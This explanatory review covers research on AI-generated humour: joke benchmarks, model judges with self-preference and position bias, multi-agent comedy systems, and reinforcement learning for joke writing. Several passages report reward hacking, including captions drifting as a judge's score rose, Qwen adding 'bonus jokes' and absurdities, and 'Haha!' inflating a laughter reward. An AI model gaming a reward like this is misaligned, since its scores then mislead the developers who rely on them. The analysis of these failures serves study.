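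OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent at explaining jokes on HumorBench, although no model exceeded 60 per cent on a harder subset. In the caption-ranking study, o3 picked the more popular caption only 67 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 80 per cent at explaining and 58 per cent at ranking. Both tests used written descriptions of the cartoons, so poor image recognition can't account for the difference.

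Explaining jokes seems to depend largely on general reasoning. Narad and colleagues found that models whose reasoning training covered only science, mathematics and code explained jokes better than versions without that training. Ranking jokes also requires knowing what an audience likes, which is why a few thousand votes helped so much. The trained model still did better with explanations than without them, so understanding a joke helps with ranking it but isn't enough.

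A network that ranks captions well doesn't necessarily help a model write better ones either. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on the votes until it ranked about 74 per cent of clearly different pairs correctly, then tried two ways of using it to improve Mistral-7B's captions. They measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's captions to those in the middle of the human ranking. Mistral's unaided captions won 26 per cent of the time. Using the network to select the best ten of 50 captions raised this to 36 per cent, but using its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning gave 25 per cent.

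In the training records, the win rate rose from 17 to 25 per cent early in the run, then fell to 5 per cent while the network's average score rose to its highest point, which is reward hacking. The network could choose between ordinary captions, but training led Mistral to write captions unlike any the network had learned to rank.

People's ratings of finished jokes are the most direct evidence about joke writing, but they need careful reading too. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)* (2026) found no significant difference between ratings of the insults in human-written and AI-written comic roasts. One kind may still be funnier, because widely varying ratings can make a real difference hard to detect.

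### Do models share people's taste?

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different task, the party game Cards Against Humanity, in which players complete a sentence with a card and the funniest card wins. The data came from an online version in which one player chose from ten cards per round. Five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) each played 4,947 of these rounds twice, with the cards in a different random order each time.

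The models chose the same card as the human player in 13 to 18 per cent of rounds, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. Picking the card that had won most often in other games, without reading the sentence, would have matched the player's choice in 19 per cent of rounds. But this method had an advantage, because it drew on about 84,000 rounds of human choices that the models never saw.

Pairs of models chose the same card in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was at most 0.09 between a model and a player, and up to 0.39 between two models. All five models chose cards about the body more often than people did, though GPT-5.2 only slightly, and cards about politics or identity less often. Similar training data could explain some of this shared taste, and so could the training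 that makes models avoid offence.

The order of the cards also affected the models' choices. DeepSeek favoured the third card and Grok the last, while Claude tended to favour the early ones. When the cards were reordered, the models chose the same card again only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model using each card's position and topic, but not the sentence, predicted 17 to 36 per cent of their choices. Position and topic don't explain every choice, but their influence makes the choices weak evidence of a sense of humour.

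Fettach and colleagues had only one player's choice for each round, so they couldn't measure how often two people would agree. If two people would agree 80 per cent of the time, the models are very poor judges, but if they would agree only 20 per cent of the time, the best models predict a player's choice almost as well as another player would.

### Checking a model judge

Researchers use model judges because they are cheap and fast. HumorRank needed 25,200 comparisons for one full set of results, too many for a small group of people to make. Ajayi and Mitra tried several kinds of judge first, and most failed.

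Asking a model for a score was the least successful approach. A judge rated four aspects of each joke from 1 to 5, and the result was converted to a scale of 100. The judge gave 88.5 per cent of the jokes exactly 70, and for almost a third of the headlines every joke tied. On a simpler scale of 1 to 20, 83 per cent of scores fell between 13 and 16. Scores this close together are of little use for ranking jokes, even if each one looks sensible on its own. Veale's joke-writing system avoids funniness scores for a similar reason.

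In paired comparisons, judges often preferred jokes from their own model. The table compares the win rate of each model's jokes when that model was the judge with their win rate on headlines in the main tournament, which Llama 3.3 70B judged.

| Model | Win rate, judging itself | Win rate, judged by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 62.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | about 75% | 49.8% |
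| Qwen3 32B | about 57.5% | 45.0% |

Ajayi and Mitra treat GPT-5's high score for its own jokes as self-preference, but an outside judge rated them almost as highly. The evidence of self-preference is stronger for Gemini, where the two scores differed by 25 points. Both models' self-judged scores are rough because they come from only five headlines, or 40 comparisons per model. Llama ranked its own jokes eighth of nine.

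The order of the options also affects these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 models often chose option A even after the two groups of captions swapped places. Judging every pair in both orders reveals this bias. Zhang and colleagues corrected for it by requiring A to lead B by a set margin, which they chose using captions of known popularity.

Another common check is to use a second judge. Ajayi and Mitra repeated the tournament with Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge, and on each set of prompts the two judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order. The ranking is therefore stable, but two model judges can agree on the wrong winner if models share a taste that people don't, as they did in the card game.

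Comparing Llama with people is a better check. Three people judged 90 pairs of jokes from the tournament, chosen so that both jokes were reasonably funny. Their agreement was 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and 0.43 with Llama added as a fourth judge. Llama therefore differed from these people about as much as they differed from each other. This is encouraging, but the standard is low when people agree so little. A stricter test would compare Llama's choice for each pair with the average choice of many people. Independent confirmation is also more important because the researchers' own model, HumorGen-7B, is in third and fourth place in the ranking.

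Even a good comparison with people can be misread. Narad and colleagues compared GPT-4o, which graded the explanations in HumorBench, with 300 human verdicts. It accepted 14.8 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 6.5 per cent of the right ones. They concluded that it was lenient and that the scores were upper limits. But a strong model gives far more right answers than wrong ones. If 90 per cent of its answers are right, GPT-4o will pass

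0.9 × 0.935 + 0.1 × 0.148 ≈ 0.856,

or 86 per cent, which is too low. With these error rates, it overstates the scores only of models whose true score is below about 69 per cent.

### A contest with human voters

SemEval is a series of contests in language processing. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) presents the series' first contest in generating humour, called MWAHAHA. Programs had to write jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese about a news headline or using particular words. In a separate part, they had to write captions for short animations. The organisers supplied no labelled examples, to encourage new jokes rather than memorised ones, according to SemEval's task description. The contest had 305 participants and 180 submissions, according to the abstract for BAHAHA, an entry that Utsav Arora worked on.

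People chose the winners of the MWAHAHA Competition by comparing two texts written for the same prompt and picking the funnier, though they could skip a pair. The competition's *Results* explains that anyone on the internet could vote and that the organisers also paid annotators. The organisers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, then recalculated the ratings on random resamples of the votes to see how much each rating might vary by chance. Systems that the votes couldn't separate shared a rank.

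Tikhonov and Ivanov's system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Its English rating was 1,041 (95 per cent confidence interval 1,009 to 1,064). If the ratings average 1,000, it would beat a typical entry about 56 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-5 won 84 per cent of its headline comparisons in HumorRank.

The result may be closer because the entries were more alike, but disagreement among voters would have the same effect. Suppose a system's jokes would win 84 per cent of votes from careful people with similar taste. If half the votes were effectively random, the same jokes would win only 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 67 per cent, and the system's lead would shrink from 288 points to 123.

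Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that choosing the funniest candidate is now harder than producing candidates. Their system wrote 50 jokes for each prompt and used a model of people's preferences to pick one. They tested this kind of model on votes from the forum site Reddit, choices by paid raters and votes from Humor Arena. It predicted people's choices 83, 64 and 77 per cent of the time, respectively, when it compared two jokes directly, and 63, 58 and 45 per cent of the time when it scored each joke separately.

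These results support comparing jokes rather than scoring them, and the difficulty of prediction makes the argument plausible. But Tikhonov and Ivanov did not ask voters to compare the chosen joke with a random one from the same 50. If the chosen jokes rarely won, selection would have contributed little, and the system's success would be due mainly to the strong models that wrote the candidates. Their comparison with a language model that was simply asked which joke was better is also hard to interpret. The model scored between 32 and 41 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the test or a different way of counting ties.

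### Can one score suit everybody?

One argument against a general score of funniness is that people show low agreement about which jokes are funnier. The *New Yorker* experts' kappa was below 0.4 even on the easier pairs, and the three people in HumorRank agreed only slightly more. If a different rater would often have chosen the other joke, the result seems to depend more on the rater than on the jokes.

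But an average can be reliable even when agreement between individuals is low. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of preferring joke A to joke B, two people will agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Yet if 101 people vote, A will win a majority about 98 per cent of the time. The *New Yorker* ranking rests on far more votes than that. A model trained on some contests could predict the results of others with 84.7 per cent accuracy, which would not have been possible if the votes had been noise.

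The average measures the taste of the people who voted. Tikhonov and Ivanov's model trained on Reddit votes predicted 83 per cent of other Reddit votes, but was right only 52 and 51 per cent of the time on the other two sets. Some preferences were more widely shared. A model trained on the paid raters' choices predicted 72 per cent of Reddit votes, and features such as a clear punchline helped on every set. These shared features could support a modest general score, but most of the accuracy on Reddit came from learning Reddit voters' particular tastes.

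Adding more voters from every audience would make the average more precise, but the average still wouldn't show whether audiences disagree. If 90 per cent of one half of the public prefers joke A and only 30 per cent of the other half does, A wins 60 per cent of the votes. It would also win 60 per cent if everyone had the same slight preference for it. A comedian choosing a joke for a particular room would want to know which was true.

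## Do groups of agents write better comedy than one?

A comedian can learn what an audience likes by performing for it and listening to the comments afterwards. Several research groups have imitated this with systems in which some language models write comedy and others criticise it. The models' weights stay fixed while they work together, so this is run-time interaction, not multi-agent training.

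### A comedy club with 35 agents

*Multi-Agent Comedy Club* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small stand-up scene with a host, five performers, three critics and 26 audience members. All 35 agents run on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and differ only in their roles and written personas. For example, the performer Leo comes from a union family and jokes about class, while an audience member named Nathan dislikes class analysis.

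In each round, the host sets a topic and every performer writes one monologue of about 1,200 words, with no chance to revise it. The critics post reviews, the audience responds, and a general discussion follows. At each step of the discussion, every agent except the host rates how much it wants to speak from 0 to 1, and up to five agents with ratings of at least 0.7 post a message. The round ends after 150 messages, or after 15 steps in a row without a message.

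The system then stores the most useful comments in a shared memory. Before a performer writes its next monologue, the system ranks the stored comments by

λ × similarity + (1 − λ) × importance + γ × recency,

where similarity measures how close a comment is in meaning to the new topic and the performer's persona, and λ and γ set the weights. If λ were 0.5, an important comment about another topic (similarity 0.4, importance 0.9) would score 0.65 before recency, and a relevant but minor one (0.7 and 0.4) would score 0.55. The highest-ranked comments go into the performer's prompt, up to a limit of 1,600 tokens.

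Hong and colleagues ran the club for 50 rounds with discussion, then ran it again on the same 50 topics without discussion. This gave them 250 pairs of monologues, each pair by the same performer on the same topic. Five people read every pair without knowing which monologue came from the run with discussion, chose the one they preferred, and rated both on 15 scales from 1 to 5.

Most of the five raters preferred the monologue from the club with discussion in 75.6 per cent of pairs (95 per cent confidence interval 69.9 to 80.5), and that version received 70.1 per cent of the individual votes. The raters often disagreed, as is usual with humour (kappa 0.24), and they split three to two on nearly half the pairs. But all five preferred the discussion version in 73 pairs, and they never all preferred the other.

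| Average rating, 1 to 5 | With discussion | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Made the rater laugh | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| The comic turn felt justified | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Memorable | 2.81 | 2.34 |
| Purpose was clear | 3.34 | 3.06 |
| Humour at others' expense | 2.69 | 2.26 |
| Humour that brings people together | 2.59 | 2.51 |

The monologues improved on every measure of craft, but even the better set scored below the middle of the scale for making people laugh. They also became more aggressive. Hong and colleagues suggest that edgier material provokes more distinctive reactions, which would be more likely to enter the memory and shape later monologues.

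They add that only 20 to 25 per cent of pairs showed better craft without more of the riskier kinds of humour. That range seems to come from a chart in which 22.8 per cent of pairs scored above average on two combined measures, one for benefit and one for safety. The two measures were almost uncorrelated, so about a quarter of pairs would be above average on both by chance. The average ratings are better evidence of a drawback, since humour at others' expense rose by 0.42 and humour that brings people together rose by only 0.08.

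### Was it the discussion or the extra text?

George Mason University's *Why did the AI agent cross the road?* (2026), an article about the project, attributes the improvement to collective learning, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The stored comments are the most likely cause of the difference, because the model, topics, personas and length limits were the same in both conditions. However, the club without discussion had an empty memory throughout, so its performers had less text to work from, and any helpful text might have improved their monologues.

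Extra computation alone is a less likely explanation. The discussions produced about 5,000 reviews and messages, or 20 for every monologue, but each performer still wrote a single draft, so the extra work could help only through the comments in the performer's prompt.

Those comments may have amounted to general writing advice. Hong and colleagues found that the monologues written after discussion tended to commit to a premise early, keep up a personification, escalate in one direction and end decisively, all of which a handbook for comedians could recommend. Researchers could give the other club 1,600 tokens from such a handbook to test whether the performers needed an audience at all, or comments about somebody else's act to test whether the feedback had to be about their own work. Hong and colleagues also cite research in which one well-prompted agent matched a group of agents on reasoning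 problems.

Hong and colleagues describe the performers' advantage as consistent across rounds. If the performers had gradually learned their audience's taste, the advantage should have grown as comments accumulated. The steady advantage fits the idea that the comments served as general advice, but it doesn't rule out learning, because one round's comments could already fill the space in the prompt.

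The confidence interval also leaves out variation between runs of the club. Hong and colleagues calculated it as if the 250 pairs were independent, but all the discussion monologues came from a single run and drew on the same memory, so one lucky piece of advice in an early round could have improved dozens of them. Several runs with separate memories would show how much the benefit varies.

### Scripts that compete

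The Comedy Club's performers never revise a monologue, whereas the system in *COMIC* (Hong, Curless and colleagues, 2026) works mainly by revision. (Susung Hong, who led this project, is not Shiwei Hong of the Comedy Club.) COMIC turns portraits, voice samples and short character descriptions into comic videos one to two minutes long, and it begins by creating its critics.

The researchers collected 4,940 data points on videos from five YouTube sketch channels, including *Saturday Night Live* and *Key & Peele*. A new video has had less time to attract viewers than an old one, so they estimated how many views each would eventually receive. They assumed that views follow an S-shaped curve,

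V(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where V(t) is the number of views at time t, L is the eventual total, r is the speed of growth and t₀ is the time at which growth is fastest. At t₀ the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 1, so a video that has a million views at that point should end up with two million. For each channel, they took 30 scripts from the most viewed, 30 from the middle and 30 from the least viewed.

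A language model read some of these scripts, labelled by popularity, and wrote instructions for ten critics with different personalities. The researchers tested how often each critic picked the more viewed of two scripts, and kept the most accurate for each channel and type of comparison.

The writing stage then works as follows:

1. The system writes several scripts and divides them among separate populations, called islands, each with its own critics. The standard version has three islands with three scripts and three critics each.
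2. On each island, every script meets every other in a round-robin tournament. Each critic picks a winner and explains what the loser lacks.
3. A model rewrites the losing script using that explanation, which encourages it to adopt the winner's strengths. The winner stays as it is.
4. The tournament starts again with the revised scripts. The main results come from the fourth generation.
5. The islands merge, all the scripts compete, and the best four go on to become videos.

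Each island has three scripts, which make three pairs. Three critics judge every pair, giving nine verdicts per island and 27 across all three islands in each generation. Other agents then plan and render the shots, and further critics correct them. The whole process takes about a day on one graphics processor and costs around $5 in language model fees.

A script's win rate on its own island can't show whether the scripts are getting funnier, so evidence of improvement has to come from outside the tournament. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, which keeps the average win rate at 50 per cent however good the scripts are.

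### How funny were the videos?

Twenty-two people rated videos from COMIC and four other systems on scales from 1 to 7. COMIC averaged 3.45 for funniness, between "slightly funny" and "moderately funny". OpenAI's Sora 2 averaged 2.73, Google's Veo 3.1 averaged 2.32, and two earlier multi-agent systems scored below 1.3. When they compared the videos with the average human-made sketch, they gave COMIC 3.05, where 3 means "slightly less funny" and 4 means "comparable".

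These scores are for whole systems, which differ in their underlying models and in the length of their videos. Susung Hong and colleagues therefore reran the two earlier systems with COMIC's own models and had a separate model judge the results against middle-ranking human sketches. The earlier systems won 2 and 3 per cent of these comparisons. COMIC won 30 per cent without its repeated revision and 44 per cent with it, so most of its advantage over the earlier systems did not depend on revision. With a panel of judges chosen separately for each channel, revision raised the win rate by less, from 31 to 39 per cent.

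People also preferred the full system to a version without critics. The difference was largest for realism and the consistency of characters and backgrounds, and smaller for the writing. The critics seem to have helped most with obvious mistakes, such as the wrong character appearing in a shot.

### What YouTube views measure

COMIC's critics learned to predict popularity, which depends on more than funniness. People choose a video partly for its title, thumbnail, a famous performer or a topical subject, and a view counts even if the viewer never laughs. YouTube's recommendations also bring more viewers to videos that are already doing well. Comparing videos only within a channel controls for the size of the channel's following, but not for these other influences. The researchers acknowledge that view counts can be "noisy proxies for humor quality".

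The critics weren't very good at predicting popularity either. Given two scripts kept back for testing, one from the top group by views and one from the bottom, they picked the more viewed script 71.6 per cent of the time. When the choice was between the top and middle groups, they were right 57.8 per cent of the time. The same critics had scored 83.0 and 64.4 per cent on the scripts used to select them, so part of their apparent skill was luck in the selection.

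Critics written without any labelled examples scored 80.2 and 64.2 per cent on the selection scripts, only slightly less than those written with 45. Most of their ability therefore came from the model's existing knowledge, and that may include information about which *Key & Peele* sketches are famous.

The critics that choose the final four scripts also judge for an academic audience rather than YouTube's, and one of the published scripts has characters fussing over free conference T-shirts. The ratings don't show whether fans of those five channels would enjoy the results.

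### More steps without better jokes

Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026), in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, report much less encouraging results with short jokes. Their system, an entry in the MWAHAHA contest, passes each news headline through four roles played by the same model. A planner chooses a comic angle, a writer drafts 12 jokes, a reflector criticises them and rewrites one or two, and a judge picks the best.

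Šuppa and colleagues then gave the agents more freedom. In one version, a coordinating agent called the four roles as tools, and a program checked the result for errors such as a missing word or a copied headline. If a joke failed the check, the agent could try again, for up to 24 rounds. Another version could explore two to four ideas at once and decide which role to call next, for up to 36 rounds. They tried both versions with four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 12 English items. In their own judgement, neither version was consistently better than the fixed sequence. The freer one often started lines of work it later abandoned.

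One headline reported that Ryanair would cut a million seats in Spain. The team's first and simplest system, using the older GPT-4.1, suggested that the airline would next sell tickets for "premium leaning against the wall". The freest version, using GPT-5, wrote a line that reads more like a correction of that joke than a joke: "Think spreadsheets, not scissors, and expect fewer tickets, not a new standing-room policy."

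A test of 12 items is too small to rule out a real benefit. The agents' jokes would have to win at least ten of the 12 comparisons to make chance an unlikely explanation. Even if they were truly better 75.6 per cent of the time, the Comedy Club's win rate, they would do so only about 41 per cent of the time. The team also judged its own systems by inspection, without a blind vote, and didn't measure the exact cost of each version.

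The contest provides firmer evidence, because people voted on jokes for 300 items in each language. The four-role system, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tied for first place in English, Spanish and Chinese with the organisers' baseline, a single prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The four-role system scored 42 points higher in Spanish, 36 lower in English and 8 lower in Chinese, but these gaps were too small to rank one above the other. The tie shows that a much simpler method could do as well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra roles, because the systems used different models.

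Text length may explain part of the contrast with the Comedy Club. A 1,200-word monologue can lose its premise, wander or stop without an ending, and a critic can point this out. A two-sentence joke has far fewer parts to repair, and if its central idea isn't funny, the writer needs a different one. GPT-4o-mini is also weaker than the models Šuppa and colleagues used, and probably had more to gain from advice.

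### When should a critic help?

A model can find faults in its own work because it writes a text one token at a time, committing to the opening before the ending exists, but reads the finished version when it acts as a critic. It can then detect that the ending doesn't follow from the set-up, or that a required word is missing. A simple program detects some of these faults better than a language model does. Šuppa and colleagues found their reflector most useful for fixing jokes into which the writer model had forced a required word.

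Funniness is harder to check, and a critic running on the writer's model may favour the same jokes. In the card-game experiment, language models agreed with each other much more than with people, so even a critic using another company's model could approve a joke that people don't find funny. Adding 30 such critics would make the verdict more consistent but no closer to the audience's. The Comedy Club shows that critics that share the writer's model can still be useful, although the raters' scores suggest that these critics improved the monologues' structure about as much as they increased the laughter.

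New material can help in a way that another opinion from the same model can't. Šuppa and colleagues noticed the biggest improvement when the planner received four examples from a collection of 98 jokes. Shang and colleagues' system for captioning cartoons also draws on a joke collection, assembled from 12 public datasets. It divides the work among three roles, none of which criticises the result. Its success therefore supports dividing the work and supplying material, but doesn't show that critics help.

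*OpenMic* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary project at Peking University, combines most of these ideas to produce Chinese stand-up routines. Five agents analyse the audience, plan the routine, write it, mark the pauses and decide whether it needs another revision. The team trained the joke writer on comedy beforehand, but its work with the other agents did not change its weights. The project offers only limited evidence about what using several agents adds.

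Even a fairly accurate critic can make scripts more alike while improving them only slightly. Suppose two scripts deserve 6 and 4 out of 10, and the script the critic ranks lower is rewritten to move halfway towards the other. If the critic is right, the 4 becomes a 5 and the average rises from 5 to 5.5. If the critic is wrong, the 6 becomes a 5 and the average falls to 4.5. A critic that is right 57.8 per cent of the time raises the average to only 5.08, and one that is right 71.6 per cent of the time raises it to 5.22. In every case, the gap between the scripts shrinks from 2 points to 1. Real revisions also introduce new ideas, which this calculation leaves out.

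COMIC's separate islands are meant to limit this effect. Susung Hong and colleagues found that differences between scripts shrank in the early generations and then recovered, which they attribute to the islands' different critics. With the same number of revisions per script, separate islands also produced a higher win rate than a single population. The model judges disagreed more about the scripts from separate islands, which may mean that some of those scripts had a distinctive style.

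All five performers in the Comedy Club share one memory, so the same advice can reach both Leo, who jokes about class, and Max, who wants to go viral. Shiwei Hong and colleagues warn that such feedback could favour some comic styles and make everyone's work more alike. Their raters compared each monologue only with its counterpart from the other club, so the scores would not have fallen if the performers had gradually become more similar.

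## What happens when a model is trained to amuse another model?

In the Comedy Club and COMIC, critics influenced particular monologues and scripts, but the writers' weights stayed the same. Reinforcement learning changes the writer's weights to fit the judge's preferences. If the judge gives slightly higher scores for some unfunny feature, training will make that feature more common in everything the model writes.

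### Writing jokes for GPT-4.1

In a simple, informal experiment from 2025, the experimenter used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write jokes that GPT-4.1 would score highly. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) cites the experiment as a precedent.

At first, GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen kept producing well-known jokes. Language models tend to do this even without such training. Larson cites a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting in which over 90 per cent of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25 jokes.

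The experimenter then gave GPT-4.1 a rubric that rewarded originality as well as humour. The score rose, and the jokes became absurd. Qwen also learned to add a "bonus joke" at the end, which helped its score. One joke featuring a tiny alien spaceship got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. The experimenter found neither that joke nor the one with the highest total funny.

The next version used a single humour score that took originality into account. Scores reached 9 out of 10, and the winners included jokes about the devil swindling people. After a restart from an earlier point in training, Qwen again ended up writing absurd jokes, which now also sounded profound, although it had not been prompted to be either. In a follow-up that rewarded unfunny jokes, the top entry included a note saying that nobody would laugh, which could raise the score without making the joke any less funny.

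Apart from a few readers who commented, only the experimenter judged these jokes, so the experiment can't show how many people would have agreed. The judge's prompt may also have been a problem. When one reader asked Claude to rate a joke from the experiment, it gave the joke 6 out of 10, but it gave the same joke 3 when the reader asked for complete honesty and mentioned that some of the jokes would be bad. A stricter prompt would probably have helped at first, but further training would then have favoured whatever the stricter judge overrated.

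### Banter over office work

Larson wanted a model that could be good-humoured in an ordinary conversation, not one that tells jokes on request. In this experiment, the model being trained, Qwen3-30B-A3B, works with a partner model on an office task, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. On scheduled turns, the partner is instructed to tease, joke, complain, swear in frustration or point out something odd. The trained model is instructed only to reply naturally in one or two sentences.

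A third model, GLM-4.5-Air, acts as the audience. After each reply, it continues the conversation as if it were another participant, and the humour reward depends on the probability that its continuation begins with laughter. The system reads this probability directly, so the audience model doesn't have to produce any laughter.

The reward also favours replies that stay close to the subject, and penalises repetition and unwanted formatting. GRPO compares eight conversations that start from the same task and schedule, and reinforces the model's replies in the conversations with the highest average reward.

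Larson reports updating only one model's weights. Its partner in the evaluations was a frozen copy of the much larger Qwen3-235B, which probably didn't learn during training either. This still counts as multi-agent training, but the two models can't develop a sense of humour together if only one of them adapts and the other teases the same way throughout training.

### How to score well without being funny

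Larson looked for ways a reply could earn the humour reward without being funny. Larson devised and tested all the tricks described here, and the trained model did not discover them.

One candidate reward, based on incongruity resolution, was meant to detect surprises that make sense. A model predicted an ordinary continuation of the conversation, then a continuation with a twist. A reply passed if it differed enough from the ordinary continuation and was closer to the one with the twist. The system measured closeness with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

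Larson tried this test on 50 witty replies and 50 replies with their words in random order. Twelve of the witty replies passed, and so did 13 of the shuffled ones. The embeddings evidently didn't reflect that the shuffled replies no longer made sense.

The obvious repair was to check whether the reply was plausible English. Larson used a chat model to measure how probable each reply was, which separated all the shuffled replies from the real ones. However, when Larson later combined this check with the surprise test, it also rejected some witty replies. This is hard to avoid because a witty reply is usually less predictable than a dull one. The combined reward also failed two broader checks. One was whether it distinguished well enough between replies in the same group, which matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every reply gets the same score. Larson abandoned this reward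 and trained with the audience model instead.

The audience model was also easy to fool. Across 500 conversations, adding "Haha!" to a reply typically made laughter about 580 times as likely (an average increase of 6.36 in the natural logarithm of its probability). A laughing emoji made it about 310 times as likely, "Nice!" made it about three times as likely, and "Okay." had practically no effect. Adding laughter probably works because one person's laughter often follows another's in the human text these models learn from.

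Larson's fix removes laughter from the copy of the conversation that the audience model reads, while leaving the actual reply unchanged. After that, "lol", "hahaha" and six other common forms had almost no effect. But the filter removes only certain expressions, and it missed three emoji and the emoticon "xD", each of which still made laughter 80 to 270 times as likely. The trained model did not exploit this gap. In about 150,000 replies from the project, the most common of the four appeared at most 15 times per 16,000 replies. The model might still learn to exploit the gap in a longer training run.

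The audience model was also more likely to laugh after the trained model's next reply, whatever that reply was, if the partner had laughed earlier in the conversation. Larson measured this by scoring the same conversations with and without the partner's laughter. On turns that followed a laugh, including the laughter raised the humour score by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the audience model six or seven times as likely to laugh. On other turns it made almost no difference.

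This is a particular problem for GRPO because the eight conversations in a group develop differently. If the partner happens to laugh in one, training reinforces what the model said there. Across 1,600 groups, the partner's laughter predicted differences in humour scores better than any other feature Larson examined, although the correlation was only 0.26. Removing laughter only from the trained model's replies would not have solved this, so the final filter applies to both speakers.

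The repair also discards information, because a partner sometimes laughs at something funny the other speaker has just said. A comedian would regard that laugh as the best available evidence that the remark was funny. A more selective method could credit a laugh only to the reply immediately before it, after adjusting for how often the partner laughs anyway. But a model trained that way might learn to exploit whatever makes this particular partner laugh.

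### A better score with little more humour

For the evaluations, Larson combined the measures into one score for each conversation:

C = F(1 − S)(1 + 0.5T)B.

- F is the share of the model's replies that stay sufficiently on topic.
- S is the highest repetition score that any of its replies received.
- T is the average humour score.
- B is 1 if every reply is free of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters and of text between asterisks. Otherwise it is 0, and so is C.

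The humour score for a single reply is

max(L + 18.4, 0) / 18.4,

where L is the natural logarithm of the probability that the audience model will begin with laughter. A reply scores 1 if laughter is certain and 0 if its probability is at most about one in 100 million. A score of 0.2 corresponds to one in 2.5 million, and a score of 0.3 to one in 390,000. A noticeable improvement in T can therefore come from laughter that remains extremely unlikely.

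If F = 0.9, S = 0.2, T = 0.2 and B = 1, then C is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.792. Raising T to 0.3 increases C to 0.828, while raising F to 1 increases it to 0.88. The same 0.1 improvement raises C more than twice as much when it is in staying on topic (F) as when it is in humour (T), so C can rise a good deal while the model becomes hardly any funnier.

Larson trained the model in three runs, each continuing from the one before. Humour had a weight of 0.3 in the training reward in the first run and 0.6 in the other two. The third run also adjusted more of the model's parameters and was the first to use the repaired audience score. Before the second run, Larson set a target of 0.015 for the improvement in T.

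| Evaluation | Change in C | Change in T |
|---|---|---|
| First run | +0.0593 | practically none |
| Second run | +0.0257 | +0.0032 |
| Third run | +0.0903 | +0.0092 |
| Third run, first repeat | +0.0951 | +0.0148 |
| Third run, second repeat | +0.1092 | +0.0086 |

The changes are measured against the original model, which had its own conversations from the same starting points. The first row is based on 500 pairs of conversations and the others on 1,000. The repeats tested the same trained model on new conversations. Both missed the target for T, the first by only 0.0002. When Larson rescored the second run's conversations with the repaired audience score, the improvement in T fell from 0.0032 to 0.0001.

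Most of the improvement in C came from avoiding faults, which is useful but isn't the same as being funnier. In the main evaluation of the third run, the number of conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110. The original model's other conversations averaged about 0.80, so raising 74 more conversations to that level adds about 0.06 to the overall average, two thirds of the gain. The increase in T contributed only about 0.003. In the two repeats, the share of replies that broke the rules on foreign characters and asterisks roughly halved.

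The small gain in T is probably real, because the three evaluations of the final model average 0.0109, about four times the standard error. The gain corresponds to a rise of about 22 per cent in the probability of laughter, from a very low starting point.

Noise in the audience score may have limited what the model learned in training. When Larson sent the audience model 200 requests at once, two scores for the same conversation typically differed by about 1.4 to 1.7 on the logarithmic scale. The target for T corresponds to a change of only 0.28 on that scale. An evaluation can average out this noise over 1,000 conversations, but GRPO learns from differences within groups of eight. Larson's scorer normally handled 24 requests at once, and the noise at that level is unknown.

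Larson didn't collect ratings from a panel of people, and accepts that the results don't show whether people would find the trained model funnier. Even perfect predictions of laughter would leave some doubt about this, because people also laugh to be polite.

Larson also tried a scorer trained on readers' votes for *New Yorker* captions. It learned to rank captions it had not seen, but when it judged replies in the office conversations, it tended to rank them in the opposite order to the audience model. Larson reviewed some of the disagreements and usually agreed with the audience model, but sometimes thought neither reply was funny. One developer's opinion is weak evidence for either scorer, but the disagreement suggests that what a scorer learns from cartoon captions may not carry over to conversation.

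### Learning from pairs of jokes

Other researchers have trained models on humour without a conversation partner. Several of them used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of existing texts. For a preferred joke w and a rejected joke l, DPO adjusts the weights to increase

m = ln [π(w) / π₀(w)] − ln [π(l) / π₀(l)],

where π is the probability that the model now gives a joke and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. If training doubles the probability of the preferred joke and halves that of the other, m is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39. The model doesn't write any new jokes during this training, so it can't drift towards strange text that a judge happens to overrate.

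In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning on the *New Yorker* votes. GPT-4o picked the best of ten captions from Mistral-7B and the best of ten from the middle of the human ranking, then chose the funnier of the two. Mistral's best caption won 12.6 per cent of the time before training, 13.2 per cent after reinforcement learning and 30.2 per cent after DPO. DPO also made Mistral's captions more varied.

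Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO did better because it never needs a score for an unfamiliar kind of caption. But when GPT-4 Turbo compared all ten captions as a group, DPO's win rate was 31.3 per cent, slightly below that of untrained Mistral with captions selected by the reward network. The human raters judged only captions by Claude 3 Opus, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed any improvement in Mistral.

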